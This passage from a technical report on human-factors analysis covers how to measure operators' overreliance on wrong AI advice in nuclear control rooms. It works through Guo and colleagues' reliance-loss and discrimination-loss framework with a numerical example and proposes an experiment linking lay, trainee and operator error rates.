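where ln is the natural logarithm. With equal losses and a sensitivity of 1.8, such a person would accept 39% of wrong advice from an AI that is wrong in 25% of cases. If the AI were wrong in 1% of cases, the same person would accept 95% of its wrong advice, because almost every rejection would be a mistake. If accepting wrong advice were 99 times as costly as rejecting right advice, the rate would fall to 18%.

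Real people may not adjust this far, although they do miss targets more often when the targets are rare (the prevalence effect). The calculation shows that a high overreliance rate does not always indicate carelessness. It also gives the analyst a reason to find out how often the operators' AI fails, and the consequences of each kind of error, before choosing a value for readiness.

### Comparing decisions with the best possible ones

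In *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, Guo and colleagues make a similar distinction but measure the loss from each problem. In their framework, a person gives a first answer, sees the AI's answer, and chooses between the two. The reliance level is how often the person chooses the AI's answer when the two differ. This rate combines right and wrong advice, so it is not the overreliance rate that an HEP requires.

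The framework compares people's actual score with three others:

- The baseline is the better of two simple rules, always following the AI or always keeping the first answer.
- The benchmark is the score of an ideal decision-maker who uses all the available information to choose the more promising answer in each case.
- The constrained benchmark is the best score possible for someone who follows the AI exactly as often as the participants did.

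The reliance loss is the gap between the benchmark and the constrained benchmark, and it comes from following the AI too often or too rarely. The discrimination loss is the gap between the constrained benchmark and the participants' score, and it comes from following the AI in the wrong cases.

In a made-up example of 100 cases, a group's first answers are right 70 times and the AI is right 76 times. The two agree in 70 cases, and both are right in 58 of them. They disagree in the other 30. In 20 of these, the case details favour the AI, which is right in 16. In the other ten, the details favour the person, and the AI is right in two.

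An ideal decision-maker follows the AI in the first 20 disagreements and keeps the first answer in the other ten, and so is right in 58 + 16 + 8 = 82 cases. The group follows the AI in 25 disagreements. The best result it could expect at that rate comes from following the AI in all of the first 20 and five of the other ten, which gives 58 + 16 + 1 + 4 = 79. It actually follows the AI in 15 of the first 20 and all of the other ten, and gets 73 right. The reliance loss is therefore three cases (82 − 79) and the discrimination loss is six (79 − 73).

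To compare tasks, Guo and colleagues divide each loss by the gap between the baseline and the benchmark. In the example, that gap is 82 − 76 = 6 cases, so the reliance loss is 50% of the possible improvement and the discrimination loss is 100%. They add up to more than 100% because the group did worse than the AI alone. Raw accuracy would be a poor way to compare this task with one where the AI is nearly always right.

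Guo and colleagues reanalysed three crowdsourced experiments. In the one on fake hotel reviews, an ideal decision-maker did only slightly better than the AI alone, so the participants' own judgement could add almost nothing.

On the law school admission questions, participants followed the AI more often than the ideal decision-maker, as the original researchers suspected. But the resulting reliance loss was small. Most of their loss was discrimination loss, which came from following the AI on the wrong questions, so a general warning to trust the AI less would not have helped much. In the third experiment, on predicting re-arrest, people who answered before seeing the AI's prediction had a smaller reliance loss but a slightly larger discrimination loss. An analyst can use such comparisons to judge whether operators would probably benefit more from information about the AI's overall accuracy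 or from help in recognising its individual errors.

The benchmark can be too demanding. Cases in these experiments often differ in so many details that each is effectively unique, so Guo and colleagues calculated an upper limit for the benchmark that treats the right answer to each case as knowable from its details. Suppose a defendant has a 40% risk of re-arrest, the person predicts no re-arrest, and the AI predicts re-arrest. If the defendant is then re-arrested, keeping the first answer counts as an avoidable error, even though it was the sensible prediction. Guo and colleagues checked their conclusions against a more cautious benchmark that groups similar cases together. The framework also doesn't cover final answers that match neither the person's first answer nor the AI's, which are common when the answer is a number.

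Scores also depend on how much harm each type of error does. An analyst could rescore the volunteers' decisions using the harm each error would do at a plant, for example by counting a missed fault as nine times as bad as a needless shutdown. This would show how harmful those decisions would be at the plant, but not what the volunteers would have decided if they had faced those consequences. The framework helps explain why a group made errors, but researchers would still have to measure how often operators accept wrong advice.

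### An experiment that would measure the missing link

To measure operators' error rate and connect it to the lay results, researchers could give lay participants, trainees and operators the same task with the same recorded advice. Some of the trainees and operators would then do a corresponding task in a realistic setting, such as a full-scope control-room simulator.

| | Simple task on a laptop | Realistic simulator |
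|---|---|---|
| Lay participants | Several hundred | None |
| Trainees | A smaller group | Some of the same people |
| Operators | A smaller group | Some of the same people |

SHEEP, the nuclear simulator programme described earlier, comes closest to this design. Park and colleagues plan to measure differences between students and operators, between two simplified simulators, and between simplified and full-scope simulators. The experiment proposed here would add lay participants and wrong AI advice. It would also observe the same operators in both settings, whereas SHEEP compares its participants with different operators whose data are in an existing database from full-scope simulators.

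The task would have to be simple enough for lay participants to learn but detailed enough for operators' knowledge to matter. Participants could run a simplified reactor with an AI adviser that diagnoses faults and is sometimes wrong. Everyone would practise until they reached the same standard on the controls, so that unfamiliarity with the screen would not be mistaken for a lack of expertise. Researchers could assign pay at random within each group to measure the effect of incentives separately. They would record each person's first and final answers and report separately how often people accepted right and wrong advice, to estimate sensitivity and readiness for each group.

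On the simple task, the difference in error rates between lay participants and trainees would mostly reflect education, and the difference between trainees and operators would mostly reflect experience. Comparing the same operators' error rates on the simple task and in the realistic simulator would show the effect of the setting. If the simulator changed trainees' error rates by a different amount than operators', the effects of expertise and setting could not simply be added together.

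The main benefit would be to designers of new displays, who could test a display on lay participants first and use the measured link to predict the operators' rate. To check such predictions, the original researchers should include several displays, leave one out, predict its rate for operators from the others, and compare the prediction with the actual rate. Boyarsky and colleagues similarly test their method by leaving out one country at a time.

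The link would hold only for similar tasks and similar AI errors. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) lists short artificial tasks and rapidly changing AI systems among the threats to applying results elsewhere. If a new version of the adviser made subtler errors, the researchers would have to measure at least part of the link again.

Testing even a small number of operators would narrow the range of ratios considerably. Suppose 20 operators each see eight wrong recommendations on the simple task and accept 30% of them. Allowing for some similarity between answers from the same person, the 95% margin of error is about nine percentage points. If the lay rate is 60% and precisely known, the ratio of lay to operator overreliance is 2, with a range of about 1.5 to 2.9, compared with about 0.59 to 19 for the ratios taken from the nuclear simulators.

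The realistic setting would give less precise results because wrong advice should be rare there. With two wrong recommendations for each of the 20 operators, the margin of error would be at least 14 points. Adding more wrong recommendations to each session would reduce that margin, but would also remind the operators to check the advice. Recruiting more operators or running more sessions would be better.
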